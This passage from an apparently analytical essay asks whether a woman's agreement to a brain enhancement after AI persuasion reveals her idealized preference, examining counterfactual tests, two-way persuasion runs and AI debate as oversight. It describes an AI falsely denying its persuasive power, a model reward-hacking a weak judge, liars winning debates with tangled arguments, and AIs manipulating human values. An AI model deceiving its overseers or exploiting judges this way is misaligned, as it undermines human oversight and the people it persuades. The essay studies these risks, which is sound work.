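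Simulated listeners can go wrong in odder ways. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 argue with language models playing the part of a person. In one pair of dialogues, about whether felons should regain the right to vote, the simulated listener started each one almost certain of the view GPT-5 was arguing against. It moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued for restoring the right and not at all when GPT-5 argued against it. Another simulated listener moved 89 points when a simple program kept repeating that a claim was false, although GPT-5's arguments had moved it by less than one point. An observer who used either listener in place of Ines would mostly be measuring the quirks of a language model.

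Moore and colleagues built a better simulated listener from a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change to one alters the others by fixed rules. Unsupported claims swayed it less easily, and the average gap between its responses to the two sides was 8 points, compared with 15 and 24 for the ordinary language models. They counted a smaller gap as better, which makes sense if the gap comes from a language model's political leanings. But if Ines has a clear idealized preference, a gap may be what the observer hopes to find, and a simulation that responded equally to both sides would hide it. The network was only slightly better at reproducing where real people's beliefs ended up. In the human conversations, about half of the participants barely changed their views, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then partly reverted, so even a good model of the average listener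 could be wrong about Ines.

She could also look at her own history. Scott Alexander did this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, after rival accounts of ancient history had each persuaded him in turn. He says that if someone insists on telling him a new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that the argument makes complete sense and then refuse to change his mind at all. He has already read several rebuttals, so he doesn't need to predict how one would affect him. If the same AI had already talked Ines into opposite views on other questions, she would have similar grounds for distrusting her reaction to its arguments.

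Better prediction would not make the test much more useful when the arguer is superhuman. With the rates assumed for the AI, someone who always answered that it could have persuaded Ines of the opposite would be right 98% of the time after a yes, and even a perfect predictor would usually leave the observer at 41%. A predictor that could identify the rare cases where the AI could not have persuaded her of the opposite would have to understand Ines extremely well, so the observer might as well ask it directly about her idealized preference. The counterfactual question still has one advantage, because researchers can check such predictions on other people by carrying out the persuasion in both directions, but they can't check opinions about idealized preferences that way.

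### Persuasion that passes when it should fail

Some bad persuasions pass this test because the AI misreports its ability. If it wants the observer to trust Ines's yes, it has a reason to deny that it could have persuaded her of the opposite. When the AI always answers honestly, a pass raises the probability of H to 68%. If it falsely denies its power in one out of ten cases where it has it, most passes are false, and a pass raises the probability only to 45%. An admission is easier to believe because the AI gains nothing by it, but it is weak evidence about H because the observer expects an admission whether H is true or false.

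Honest answers can also mislead. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or simple errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. He asks whether the novel brainwashes its readers or shows them a more compelling way of life. After reading it you would believe the second, but so would a victim of brainwashing.

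The novel works because of its message, and its author could not have achieved the same effect with the opposite one. If no equally powerful book turns egoists into altruists, a convert's egoism passes the counterfactual test. Carlsmith concludes that a ban on content-independent persuasion is too narrow, since some ideas that could take over a mind might do so because of their content.

The clinic's AI might find something similar. Perhaps a vivid account of sudden understanding, like hearing music after a lifetime of deafness, would persuade 95% of people to accept the treatment, whatever their idealized preference. And perhaps no case for staying as they are is equally gripping, so the AI could turn only 10% of them firmly against it. Ines's yes would then pass the test easily. But the account works equally well whether H is true or false, so her yes has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves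 the probability of H at 40%.

The test can go wrong like this because it compares two conversations with the same Ines. How much evidence her yes provides depends on a different comparison, between how well the case for accepting would have worked if her idealized preference were to accept and how well it would have worked if her idealized preference were to refuse. An imbalance between the two conversations may reflect her idealized preference, but it may equally reflect a common human weakness or the fact that one side has better stories. To take a pass as support for H, the observer needs some reason to rule out these other explanations. One way would be to ask whether the same account of sudden understanding also persuades people who plainly have good reasons to refuse, such as a medical condition that would make the treatment useless to them.

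### Attachments that any upbringing would have produced

Carlsmith also gives a counterexample from the other side. People grow attached to their home town and family, and with a different upbringing they would have grown attached to different ones. These attachments are content-independent to some extent, but few people would call them illegitimate. Ines's loyalty to her oldest friends, which is one of her main reasons for refusing, is similar. If her parents had moved when she was five, she would probably feel the same loyalty to other people.

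The counterexample is a serious problem for anyone who treats content-independence as proof that a value is not really one's own. If the observer dismissed Ines's new wish for enhancement on that ground, they would also have to dismiss her loyalty and much else she cares about to be consistent.

The test can still be used more narrowly, as a check on evidence. Someone's love for the town where they grew up is poor evidence that it suited them better to begin with than other towns would have, for the same reason that Ines's yes is poor evidence of what she would have wanted on reflection before she met the AI. That love can still be a good reason for them to stay. A preference may deserve respect now even though its origin shows nothing about what the person wanted before they had it.

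Another difference is that nobody chose Ines's school friends so that she would refuse an enhancement decades later, whereas the clinic chose which side its AI would argue. That may be a good reason to object to the AI's influence, but the objection is about who controls the process, and it doesn't follow from content-independence alone.

### Reading the result

If Ines's agreement fails the test, the observer should go back to an estimate close to the original 40%. The failure does not count in favour of refusal, because an AI that can persuade her of either answer will sometimes persuade her of the right one. It also does not show that the AI deceived her, and it may not show that the AI overpowered a settled preference, since Ines would also be easy to persuade either way if acceptable ways of idealizing her led to different answers. The test does not settle what she and the clinic should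 do after a failure.

A finding that the arguer could not have persuaded Ines to refuse deserves more attention, partly because such a finding would be rare with a superhuman arguer. It suggests that something about Ines or the subject made the case for refusal fail. Before raising the estimate much, the observer would want to know that the finding came from a source with a good record of predicting persuasion, and that the case failed because of what Ines would want on reflection and not because of a weakness she shares with nearly everyone.

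## Running the persuasion in both directions

The two-way run is the symmetry test that replaces the counterfactual test's prediction with results. Researchers have the arguer argue for accepting and, separately, for refusing, then compare how well each case works. A superhuman arguer can probably get either answer, so researchers learn more by measuring how much harder one answer was to produce than the other.

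### Who should hear both cases

The obvious test is to have the AI spend a second evening arguing for refusal with Ines herself, after she agrees and before the clinic treats her. The trouble is that she would not start both conversations in the same state of mind. By the second evening she will have heard the whole case for accepting and seen the AI change sides, and she may be reluctant to reverse herself twice in a week. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave people had the same drawback as a test, because those people had already heard that the first AI had misled them.

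The order of two questions can change people's answers even when nobody is trying to persuade them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and to other people, and found that order affected both groups about equally. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, used two trolley dilemmas, in which someone either diverts the trolley or pushes a person into its path. The share of participants who gave the two acts the same moral rating was 24% when the diverting case came first and 45% when the pushing case did. Among ethics professors, some of whom saw a trapdoor in place of the push, the figures were 26% and 56%.

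Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this did not shrink the order effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion. But one earlier finding did not recur. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed a general principle that separates the two cases if they saw the diverting case first, compared with 46% if they saw it second. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%. Order seems to affect verdicts on particular cases more reliably than it affects endorsement of principles, and Ines is giving a verdict on a particular case.

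Some of this may be reasonable, since people can learn something from the first case that bears on the second. But once Ines has learned something, she is a different listener. With many participants, researchers could present the case for accepting first to half of them and the case for refusing first to the other half, so that any advantage of speaking last would help both sides equally. That advantage can be large. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), an AI judge of debates between AI models strongly favoured whichever model replied second in all but one of the pairings tested. Ines can hear the two cases in only one order, so researchers could not cancel out the advantage for her.

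Suppose instead that researchers could simulate Ines accurately and start every run from the same saved state. Each copy would have the memories, beliefs and mood that Ines had before her conversation, and would hear only one of the two cases, which would remove the order problem. But the copies would have to respond to arguments as Ines does, and current models often respond differently from people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people and AI models read short debates on unfamiliar scientific topics and pick the true statement. The debates raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. Most models showed no gain like the human one. A simulation of Ines built on one of these models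 could inherit its way of reacting to arguments, although the models in the study were not imitating anyone in particular.

Copies also raise a moral problem that gets worse as the simulation becomes more accurate, because a copy that reacts to every argument as Ines would may also feel fear and regret as she would. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, notes that even people who think consciousness depends on what a mind is made of normally accept that the right kind of digital mind could be conscious. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, mention that AI systems whose interests matter morally may have rights, and that we may owe them some autonomy in determining their own values. An arguer without limits would violate that autonomy in each copy, perhaps by lying to it. If the copy came to want the treatment, it would want something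 nobody intended to give it, and the researchers would shut it down either way.

Ines might consent in advance, and every copy would remember consenting. But people who agree to an experiment sometimes want to leave halfway through. If the researchers let copies leave, the most distressed would drop out, which would distort the results. The researchers could store the copies instead of deleting them, but that would not undo any deception. A cruder simulation would raise fewer of these worries but be a worse guide to Ines.

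The practical choice today is to recruit many people like Ines and randomly assign each to hear one case. The two groups are then alike on average, and nobody hears both sides. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues had a single AI argue for a true statement in some conversations and for a false one in others. People's accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%. If equal numbers heard each side, the AI must have been about as successful with the false statements as with the true ones. But the study divided 507 people among five experiments, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

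This design fails if people who otherwise resemble Ines have different idealized preferences. Suppose that 40% of the recruits have an idealized preference to accept. When the AI urges these people to accept, 80% accept, and when it urges them to refuse, only 30% refuse. For the other 60% of recruits, the two rates are reversed. Across the whole group, the AI succeeds 50% of the time when it urges acceptance and 60% of the time when it urges refusal. Each subgroup has a 50-point gap, but the researchers see only a 10-point gap, from which they can learn nothing about Ines's subgroup.

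### A hundred runs in each direction

Suppose accurate copies of Ines do exist, and researchers run the persuasion on 100 of them in each direction. As in the counterfactual test, a copy counts as accepting only if it ends firmly in favour, and as refusing only if it ends just as firmly against. Copies that start in the same state can still give different answers, because the AI's wording and the copy's reactions are both partly random.

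With no limits on the AI, 97 copies accept when it urges them to accept, and 93 refuse when it urges them to refuse. The gap is 4 points. If p and q are the two success rates and n is the number of runs in each direction, the usual margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n] = 1.96 × √[(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 100] ≈ 0.06

Chance alone could easily produce a 4-point gap when the margin is 6, so the observer has no good reason to think that one answer was harder to get than the other.

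The researchers then repeat the experiment with fresh copies, but give the AI only one hour and let it make only accurate statements. Now 80 copies accept when urged to accept, and 30 refuse when urged to refuse. That 50-point gap, with a margin of error of about 12 points, is far too large to be due to chance.

The first set of runs did not show this difference because the AI nearly always succeeded. If a champion weightlifter can pick up both of your suitcases, you have not learned which is heavier. You would learn more by seeing whether a child can lift each one, or by timing how long the weightlifter can hold each one.

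Changing only the time limit has the same effect. Suppose the AI may use only accurate statements and, in each direction, its chance of persuading an unpersuaded copy is the same every minute. If it persuades 80% of copies in one direction and 30% in the other after an hour, we can calculate the percentages for other times.

| Time allowed | Accept when urged to accept | Refuse when urged to refuse | Gap in points |
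|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| 2 hours | 96% | 51% | 45 |
| 4 hours | over 99% | 76% | 24 |
| 8 hours | over 99% | 94% | 6 |

Refusal is equally hard to produce in every row, but the gap is small whenever the AI has so little time that it nearly always fails or so much that it nearly always succeeds. The time the AI needs is a better measure. Under these assumptions, it persuades half of the copies to accept within 26 minutes but takes almost two hours, about four and a half times as long, to persuade half to refuse. This ratio does not depend on how long the researchers let the AI argue. They could also count the arguments the AI uses, or find the weakest arguer that can get each answer. Real conversations will not follow this rule so neatly, since an arguer may run out of good points, but researchers who record times can see that happening.

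The limited runs changed two things at once, so the observer cannot tell whether the gap opened because the AI had less time or because it could not lie. The researchers would have to impose each limit separately to find out. Limits can also favour one side, as the accuracy rule did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. If the clinic has followed hundreds of patients but nobody who refused treatment, the AI will have many accurate statements to make about life after treatment and few about life without it. The gap would then reflect which studies the clinic paid for. A one-hour limit favours whichever case is quicker to explain.

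### What else could produce the gap

The margin of error covers only chance variation between runs. Even if the gap is real, the observer still needs to know how often such a gap would appear if Ines's idealized preference were to refuse. Suppose a gap this large towards acceptance appears for 50% of people whose idealized preference is to accept and 25% of those whose idealized preference is to refuse. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and the observer's estimate that Ines's idealized preference is to accept rises from 40% to 57%. If the rates are 50% and 45%, the estimate rises only to 43%. Testing a million copies of Ines would shrink the margin of error to almost nothing, but it wouldn't show which pair of rates is right.

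One rival explanation is the listener's starting opinion. Researchers can measure its effect by adding runs in which the AI spends the hour on another subject. Suppose that 2 of 100 copies of Ines then end firmly in favour and 25 firmly against. The case for accepting has added 78 acceptances and the case for refusing only 5 refusals, so her starting opinion was masking part of the difference. But suppose that 75 of her brother's 100 copies firmly accept and 5 firmly refuse without hearing any argument. If 80 also firmly accept after the case for accepting and 30 firmly refuse after the case for refusing, his 50-point gap came almost entirely from his starting opinion. The AI won over 5 of the 25 copies who were not already firm acceptors (20%) and 25 of the 95 who were not already firm refusers (26%).

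Costello and colleagues did not include a group that heard no argument, because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked with the AI about something unrelated. They had also recruited people who were unsure. Ines begins on one side, so the no-argument runs are essential in her case.

The gap might also come from the AI. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had them argue for and against those opinions in debates judged by an AI. All four won more often when they argued for their own opinions. If the clinic's AI favours enhancement, it may argue better for that side. But when another model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the models' own opinions as clearer and more relevant. The debate judge also usually chose the same side of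 a question whichever model was defending it, so the models may have won with their own opinions partly because the judge already shared them. Someone observing Ines could similarly mistake the effect of her own opinion for the effect of the AI's skill, or the reverse.

Using several arguers helps to separate the effect of the side from the effect of the arguer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a similar precaution in debates where some answers were easier to defend than others. Each debater argued both sides, and averaging its results gave a fair measure of its skill. Here the observer wants to compare the sides, so she can average over the arguers instead. If models that favour enhancement and models that oppose it all persuade Ines to accept more easily than to refuse, the gap is probably not due to one model's enthusiasm.

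The arguers also have to try equally hard in both directions. Costello and colleagues had a separate model check whether the AI was trying to persuade people of its assigned side. In their first experiment, it was trying in 97% of the conversations where it argued for the theory and 98% of those where it argued against. Researchers testing Ines would want similar figures, and would also check that the arguers followed any accuracy rule equally well on both sides.

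Ines's own fears and biases may also affect her answer. Perhaps she watched a parent lose their memory, and accurate statements about ageing frighten her into accepting. An idealized Ines might still have that fear, or might have got over it. To see how much depends on such things, the researchers can start some copies calm and others anxious. Suppose the gap is 90 points in the anxious copies and 10 in the calm ones. If half the copies are anxious, the average is still 50, but the observer now knows that most of the gap depends on anxiety.

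The wording and order of the facts should vary as well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to choose between saving some of the people in danger for certain and gambling on saving all of them. Among them, 32% gambled when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% gambled when equivalent options described how many would die. If the gap between the two directions of persuasion appears under only one description of the treatment's risks, it is poor evidence of Ines's idealized preference. If the gap reverses when the order of the facts changes, Ines may be path dependent and may have no single idealized preference.

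These controls cannot remove a bias that Ines has in every mood and under every description, such as a weakness for vivid stories. The researchers could look for such a bias by running the same test on questions where her idealized preference is obvious, such as whether to drink water when she is dehydrated. If the answer she is more easily persuaded of is nearly always the right one for her on those questions, they have some reason to trust the gap on enhancement. But this assumes her biases are the same on both kinds of question, and few everyday questions resemble the one about enhancement.

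### Training an arguer to be better at being right

Developers could try to build an arguer whose success would be stronger evidence of people's idealized preferences, instead of testing an existing one. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could help people form accurate beliefs, uses the term "asymmetric persuasion" for how well an AI can persuade people of true things compared with how well it can persuade them of anything. Suppose that an AI could persuade 90% of the people whose idealized preference was to accept the enhancement, but only 15% of the others. The likelihood ratio would be 6, and Ines's agreement would raise the observer's estimate that her idealized preference was to accept from 40% to 80%.

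One proposal is to train such an AI by rewarding it when it convinces people of something provably right and penalizing it when it convinces them of something provably wrong. The hope is that it would learn to argue well only for correct conclusions, even on questions where nobody can prove the answer.

Ordinary training tends to push the other way because, as Forethought points out, it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model rewarded according to a weaker model's verdicts quickly learned to exploit systematic errors in its judge, and its performance on the real task got worse. Training it against a critic reduced the problem. The researchers could see both effects because they had correct answers to compare with the judge's verdicts, which they would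 not have had for questions like Ines's.

Developers could ask professional philosophers to grade the AI's arguments, but an AI trained on their grades learns to produce whatever philosophers find convincing. If the order of two cases can more than double the share of ethics professors who treat them alike, a capable AI could learn to choose the order that earns the best grade. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers should grade the quality of the reasoning and ignore whether they agree with the conclusion. The AIs that do best would then grade the next generation, and so on. This works if each grader can recognize philosophy better than its own. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that equally skilful reasoning might lead to different conclusions, in which case better and better graders might never favour the correct one.

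Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, explains why an AI is harder to evaluate on ethics than on other subjects where evidence is slow to arrive. Developers can't yet check an AI's forecasts about the distant future, but they can grade it on shorter-term forecasts and hope the skill carries over. Ethics provides no such feedback over any period. People change their moral views and sometimes come to agree, but that doesn't settle whether the views they agree on are right. Asking people what they think doesn't always solve the problem either, because the AI may know that their answer depends on how it puts the question. If Ines had to judge whether the AI had made its case fairly, the AI could influence her judgment by how it described the case.

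Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog reports it, is meant to make up for the lack of feedback. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would see which AI did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust its answers on questions nobody can check. The last step is the weak point, because methods that work for forecasting may not work for ethics, and an AI might reason perfectly from the wrong intuitions.

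Claims about idealized preferences may be easier to verify than other ethical claims. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the truth in some area depends on what people would care about under certain conditions, an AI could verify it. For Ines, this would mean choosing an idealization procedure and running accurate copies of her through it. Anyone who could do that would already have an answer about Ines and would not need the arguer. But they might run copies of a few volunteers through the procedure, use the results to train an arguer, and use the arguer on everyone else. The training would be only as good as the chosen procedure, and people who favoured a different one would have no reason to accept its results.

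Tests on checkable questions are better at showing that an arguer is misleading than that it is trustworthy. Forethought proposes having a team make an AI as subtly misleading as possible about events up to a year away, to see whether the people it advises notice. If they end up with terrible forecasts, it would be sensible to assume that a deceptive AI could also mislead them about the distant future. The same goes for idealized preferences. If the clinic's AI can talk people into false answers they could have checked, nobody should rely on its success with Ines. Even if it can't, it may still be able to mislead people on questions they can't check.

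A successfully trained arguer would also be hard to test. It might be unable to argue convincingly for the answer it thinks is wrong, or it might be able to but decline, as GPT-5.2 mostly did when researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories. Either way, a two-way run would show a large gap between the two directions because of the AI's opinion of what Ines would want on reflection. To learn how Ines herself responds to the two cases, the researchers would need an arguer still willing and able to argue for both.

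## Putting two opposing arguers before the same person

A two-way run needs several listeners who start in the same state, but there is only one Ines. Two opposing arguers are equally capable and argue for opposite answers before the same person. Ines hears both cases in one evening and answers once, so nobody has to copy her or find people like her.

In a two-way run, a copy of Ines who hears the case for accepting never learns what the arguer left out. When the arguers face each other, each has a reason to tell her what the other omitted. If a lone superhuman arguer could persuade her either way, her agreement wouldn't show which case was stronger. Putting opposing arguers before her can reveal a small difference between the cases, even when both are very persuasive. But the result is misleading if the setup favors one side, and the observer gets only one answer from Ines.

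### A debate about the enhancement

Suppose both arguers are copies of the clinic's AI. The arguer for acceptance begins with Ines's fear that the treatment will dull her emotions. It cites a trial in which patients' emotional responses were the same a year after treatment as before. The arguer for refusal replies that a fifth of the patients dropped out and that the results covered only those who stayed. The first arguer then cites a later survey that reached nearly all the dropouts and found no dulling among them either. Ines can look up the survey, and the arguer for refusal drops the point.

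The arguer for refusal brings up her friendships instead, telling her that one patient in twenty loses an old friend within a year. The arguer for acceptance agrees, but adds that one untreated person in twenty-five does too. The treatment therefore seems to lead about one more patient in a hundred to lose an old friend within a year.

The arguer for refusal accepts that figure, then points out that most patients who lost a friend say they don't miss them. Ines might outgrow someone she now loves and feel nothing. The arguer for acceptance answers that Ines doesn't miss the friends she had when she was six, and doesn't consider that a tragedy. Both remarks are true, but Ines can't learn from a survey how much they should matter to her.

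If each had argued alone, the first arguer could have cited the trial without mentioning the dropouts, and the second could have said "one in twenty" without mentioning untreated people. In each of the disputes about emotions and the number of lost friendships, one side had a fact that the other could not answer. But neither had made a mistake that the other could expose when they argued about whether outgrowing a friend is a loss.

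### Why opposition should bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when people with a stake in a decision will reveal everything relevant to it. They assumed that the decision-maker can verify whatever the parties tell her. If she is well informed about the issues and the parties' aims, and thinks strategically, she may not need competition between them, because she can treat a party's silence as a bad sign. If she lacks the knowledge or the strategic skill, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even eliminate her need for either if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of one of the results, from their work on competition between persuaders, everything relevant is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known.

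Suppose the first speaker names three heads out of ten flips of the coin that favours heads or tails by two to one, and a rival then names the other seven flips, all tails. The listener now has the full record, so she no longer needs to work out how the first speaker chose what to report. The probability that the coin favours heads falls from about 59% to about 6%.

Ines would benefit in the same way, since a superhuman arguer's choices are very hard for her to model. But she has to be able to check what the arguers tell her, and they have to be real opponents. If both also want to protect the clinic's reputation, neither will mention a trial that the clinic buried.

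### The proposal to train AI by debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such contests to supervise AI systems that know much more than their supervisors. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depended on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

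Irving and colleagues' main example is about a preference. Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear every consideration about both places, because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case. But Irving and colleagues assumed that the judge could rank any two destinations once she knew the facts, and Ines may be unable to do that with her two options.

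A simplified debate shows how opposition changes the persuade-either-way problem. Ines hears one argument x for accepting and one reply y for refusing, and J(x, y) is the answer she then gives. The arguer for acceptance can guarantee a yes if

∃x ∀y: J(x, y) = yes

Either some argument gets a yes whatever the reply, or every argument has a reply that gets a no, in which case the arguer for refusal can guarantee a no. A lone arguer might be able to get either answer from Ines, but two perfect opponents can't both guarantee the answer they want in the same debate.

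Hearing both sides doesn't guarantee that the right side wins. If Ines always believes the last thing she heard, whoever speaks last wins. Irving and colleagues wrote that the method isn't working if each new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, and that one can check by asking for the judge's opinion along the way.

They also let the debaters choose their answers, so that nobody had to defend a bad one. A debater could even argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and would win unless the opponent found a decisive advantage for one of them. Ines's debate should leave room for such an answer, since she may have no single idealized preference. But debaters who can choose may also switch to the side the judge seems likely to favour, as models often did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) after reading a description of a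 judge who disagreed with them. If the judge is someone who refuses enhancement, both arguers might choose to argue for refusal.

Later work has found ways for a liar to win. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes arguments so tangled that an honest opponent cannot efficiently find the false step and show it to the judge. A superhuman arguer could probably construct such an argument about the treatment's effects, so a liar might win even the factual part of Ines's debate.

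### How people have judged AI debates

In the most relevant experiments, researchers compared debate with a single AI adviser told to argue for either the true or the false answer. That adviser resembles the clinic's AI, which would argue for acceptance whatever Ines's idealized preference was.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with either one adviser or two debaters. The adviser and debaters were all versions of GPT-4o with access to sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with one adviser.

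Ines has changed her mind, so the observer wants to know how much a change of mind reveals. Rahman and colleagues give counts that let us work this out for claims that are true or false.

| What people heard | Wrong first answers they corrected | Right first answers they abandoned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing against their first answer | 75% | 51% | 1.5 |
| Two opposing debaters | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |

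People changed their minds less often after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but when they did, it was better evidence that they had been wrong. If the same ratios applied to Ines, her yes would raise the probability of H, the hypothesis that her idealized preference is to accept, from 40% to 50% after one adviser and to 67% after a debate. The difference is mainly because people kept more of their correct answers after a debate, in which somebody defended those answers. A lone adviser talked them out of half of their correct answers.

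In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, short debates improved people's accuracy and a single adviser did not, which supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The debate group's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but random changes of mind could have lifted it towards 50%, and with roughly a hundred people in the group, 58% is not clearly better than 50%. The results on confidence may be more useful to the observer. Across the debate conditions, people were right 61% of the time, but those who reported at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. The single adviser made people more confident without making them more accurate. If Ines feels sure of her answer, her confidence should therefore count for more after a debate than after hearing a single adviser.

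Hearing both sides has not always helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Everyone could question an AI that they knew was usually right, but half first read its arguments for both answers. That half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both sides seemed to help when the AI's own answer was wrong, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. So debate may add little to a reliable adviser's opinion. Its advantage is that it protects people from an adviser that is unreliable or has been told which side to take.

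The least encouraging results are in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Its 369 participants each read an AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon or fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants could identify the rewritten side, and they were less likely than the others to choose it.

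Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker won 63% of the time when right and 59% when wrong, a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, close to the 1.06 for the clinic's AI arguing alone in the opening calculation. However, Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so some of the gap may come from the stories. They also made the task hard by choosing as the second suspect the innocent person most readers had suspected.

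None of these judges faced a superhuman arguer, and every question had a correct answer. The studies support using debate to test claims about what the treatment does, if Ines can check the evidence and the format doesn't favour either side.

### When the dispute is about what to care about

Irving and colleagues noted that someone could trust debate for telling cats from dogs in pictures but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether debate could lead people to give up mistaken moral feelings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* likewise warns that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from the mathematical problems it covers.

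The hope that the debater arguing for the truth will win depends on there being evidence against the other side. A debater who denies that patients dropped out of a trial has to explain away the records. But no record contradicts a debater who tells Ines that outgrowing a friend is no loss. If there is a truth about what she would conclude on reflection, it is a fact about her psychology, and the debaters can learn it only from her reactions to what they tell her.

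Balancing two arguers may still work if Ines's curiosity really is stronger than her loyalty, meaning that it would win under every acceptable idealization procedure. If two equally skilled arguers appealed to these wishes, the stronger wish might decide the outcome. This is the best case for using opposing arguers on questions of value, but their skill has to be very nearly equal. If the two wishes are close in strength, even a slightly better metaphor from one arguer could decide the result.

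The 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues suggest how hard it would be to achieve such fairness, though their AI judge may not react as people do. When both debaters spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time. Skill also mattered, since the strongest debater won more than 70% of the time even though every model argued both sides. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage, but in the detective debates the first speaker did better, so an observer can't correct for speaking order just by discounting the second speaker.

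Some of these problems have partial remedies. Two copies of one AI have the same general ability, though they may not argue equally well for both answers. They can also make their statements simultaneously, which removes any advantage from speaking first or last. Irving and colleagues also suggested running a second debate with the order reversed, but by then Ines would already have heard the arguments. Several judges can vote on who committed a crime, and voting improved people's accuracy in the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. Voting would not help with Ines's values, because other people's votes would mostly show what those people care about.

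Equally skilled arguers could also make Ines's values a worse guide than they were before. Wei Dai has argued that even well-meaning AIs might unintentionally corrupt human values. He compares human values to image classifiers, which work on ordinary pictures but fail on pictures designed to fool them. Human values may similarly give sensible answers only in a limited range of situations. An AI trying to find out what people most want could in effect search for the cases where their values go wrong.

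A debate could easily become such a search. Each arguer looks for whatever will move Ines most, and the statement it finds may move her because of a quirk in how she reacts. Her feelings about friendship developed among people with minds much like hers, and they may not be stable when she considers a mind far beyond that. This can happen even if neither arguer lies or wishes her harm.

Irving and colleagues hoped that the opposing debater would protect the judge from manipulation. If statements are short, manipulating the judge should take several of them, and the opponent can win by pointing out the attempt. Dai's argument suggests that this defence is harder than it sounds, because an AI learning to manipulate people can easily check whether they changed their minds, but nobody has an equally clear way to tell manipulation from useful discussion. When one arguer accuses the other of manipulating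 Ines, the accusation may be true, or the arguer may be making it only because it is the most persuasive thing to say next.

One reply to Dai was that explicit reasoning should help people notice when a quick reaction is wrong. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can err in the same direction. He doubted that a check that often works against human persuaders would work against much stronger ones. He also thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, given enough time and discussion with other friendly people. Ines has only a single evening with two superhuman arguers, so she gets neither enough time nor that kind of discussion.

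Dai also expects simple values to have an advantage in such contests. People who are sure they need no further moral development can have their AI block any message that might change them, but people with complex values who are still uncertain would lose the chance to learn if they did the same. Either arguer can persuade Ines because she cares about several things and doesn't know how to weigh them. If she cared only about being as intelligent as possible, or had an absolute rule against altering her brain, one of the arguers couldn't persuade her.

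The same advantage could affect the arguers' cases. "You will reason better" is easy to state and defend. An account of how curiosity, loyalty and a sense of self fit together in Ines's life gives an opponent much more to attack. In the debates Irving and colleagues proposed, exposing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win, which would make a complicated case even harder to defend. The advantage can also favour refusal, because "never alter your brain" is just as simple. Either way, a verdict that depends on which side has the simpler case would be poor evidence about someone with complicated values.

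### Reading her answer after a debate

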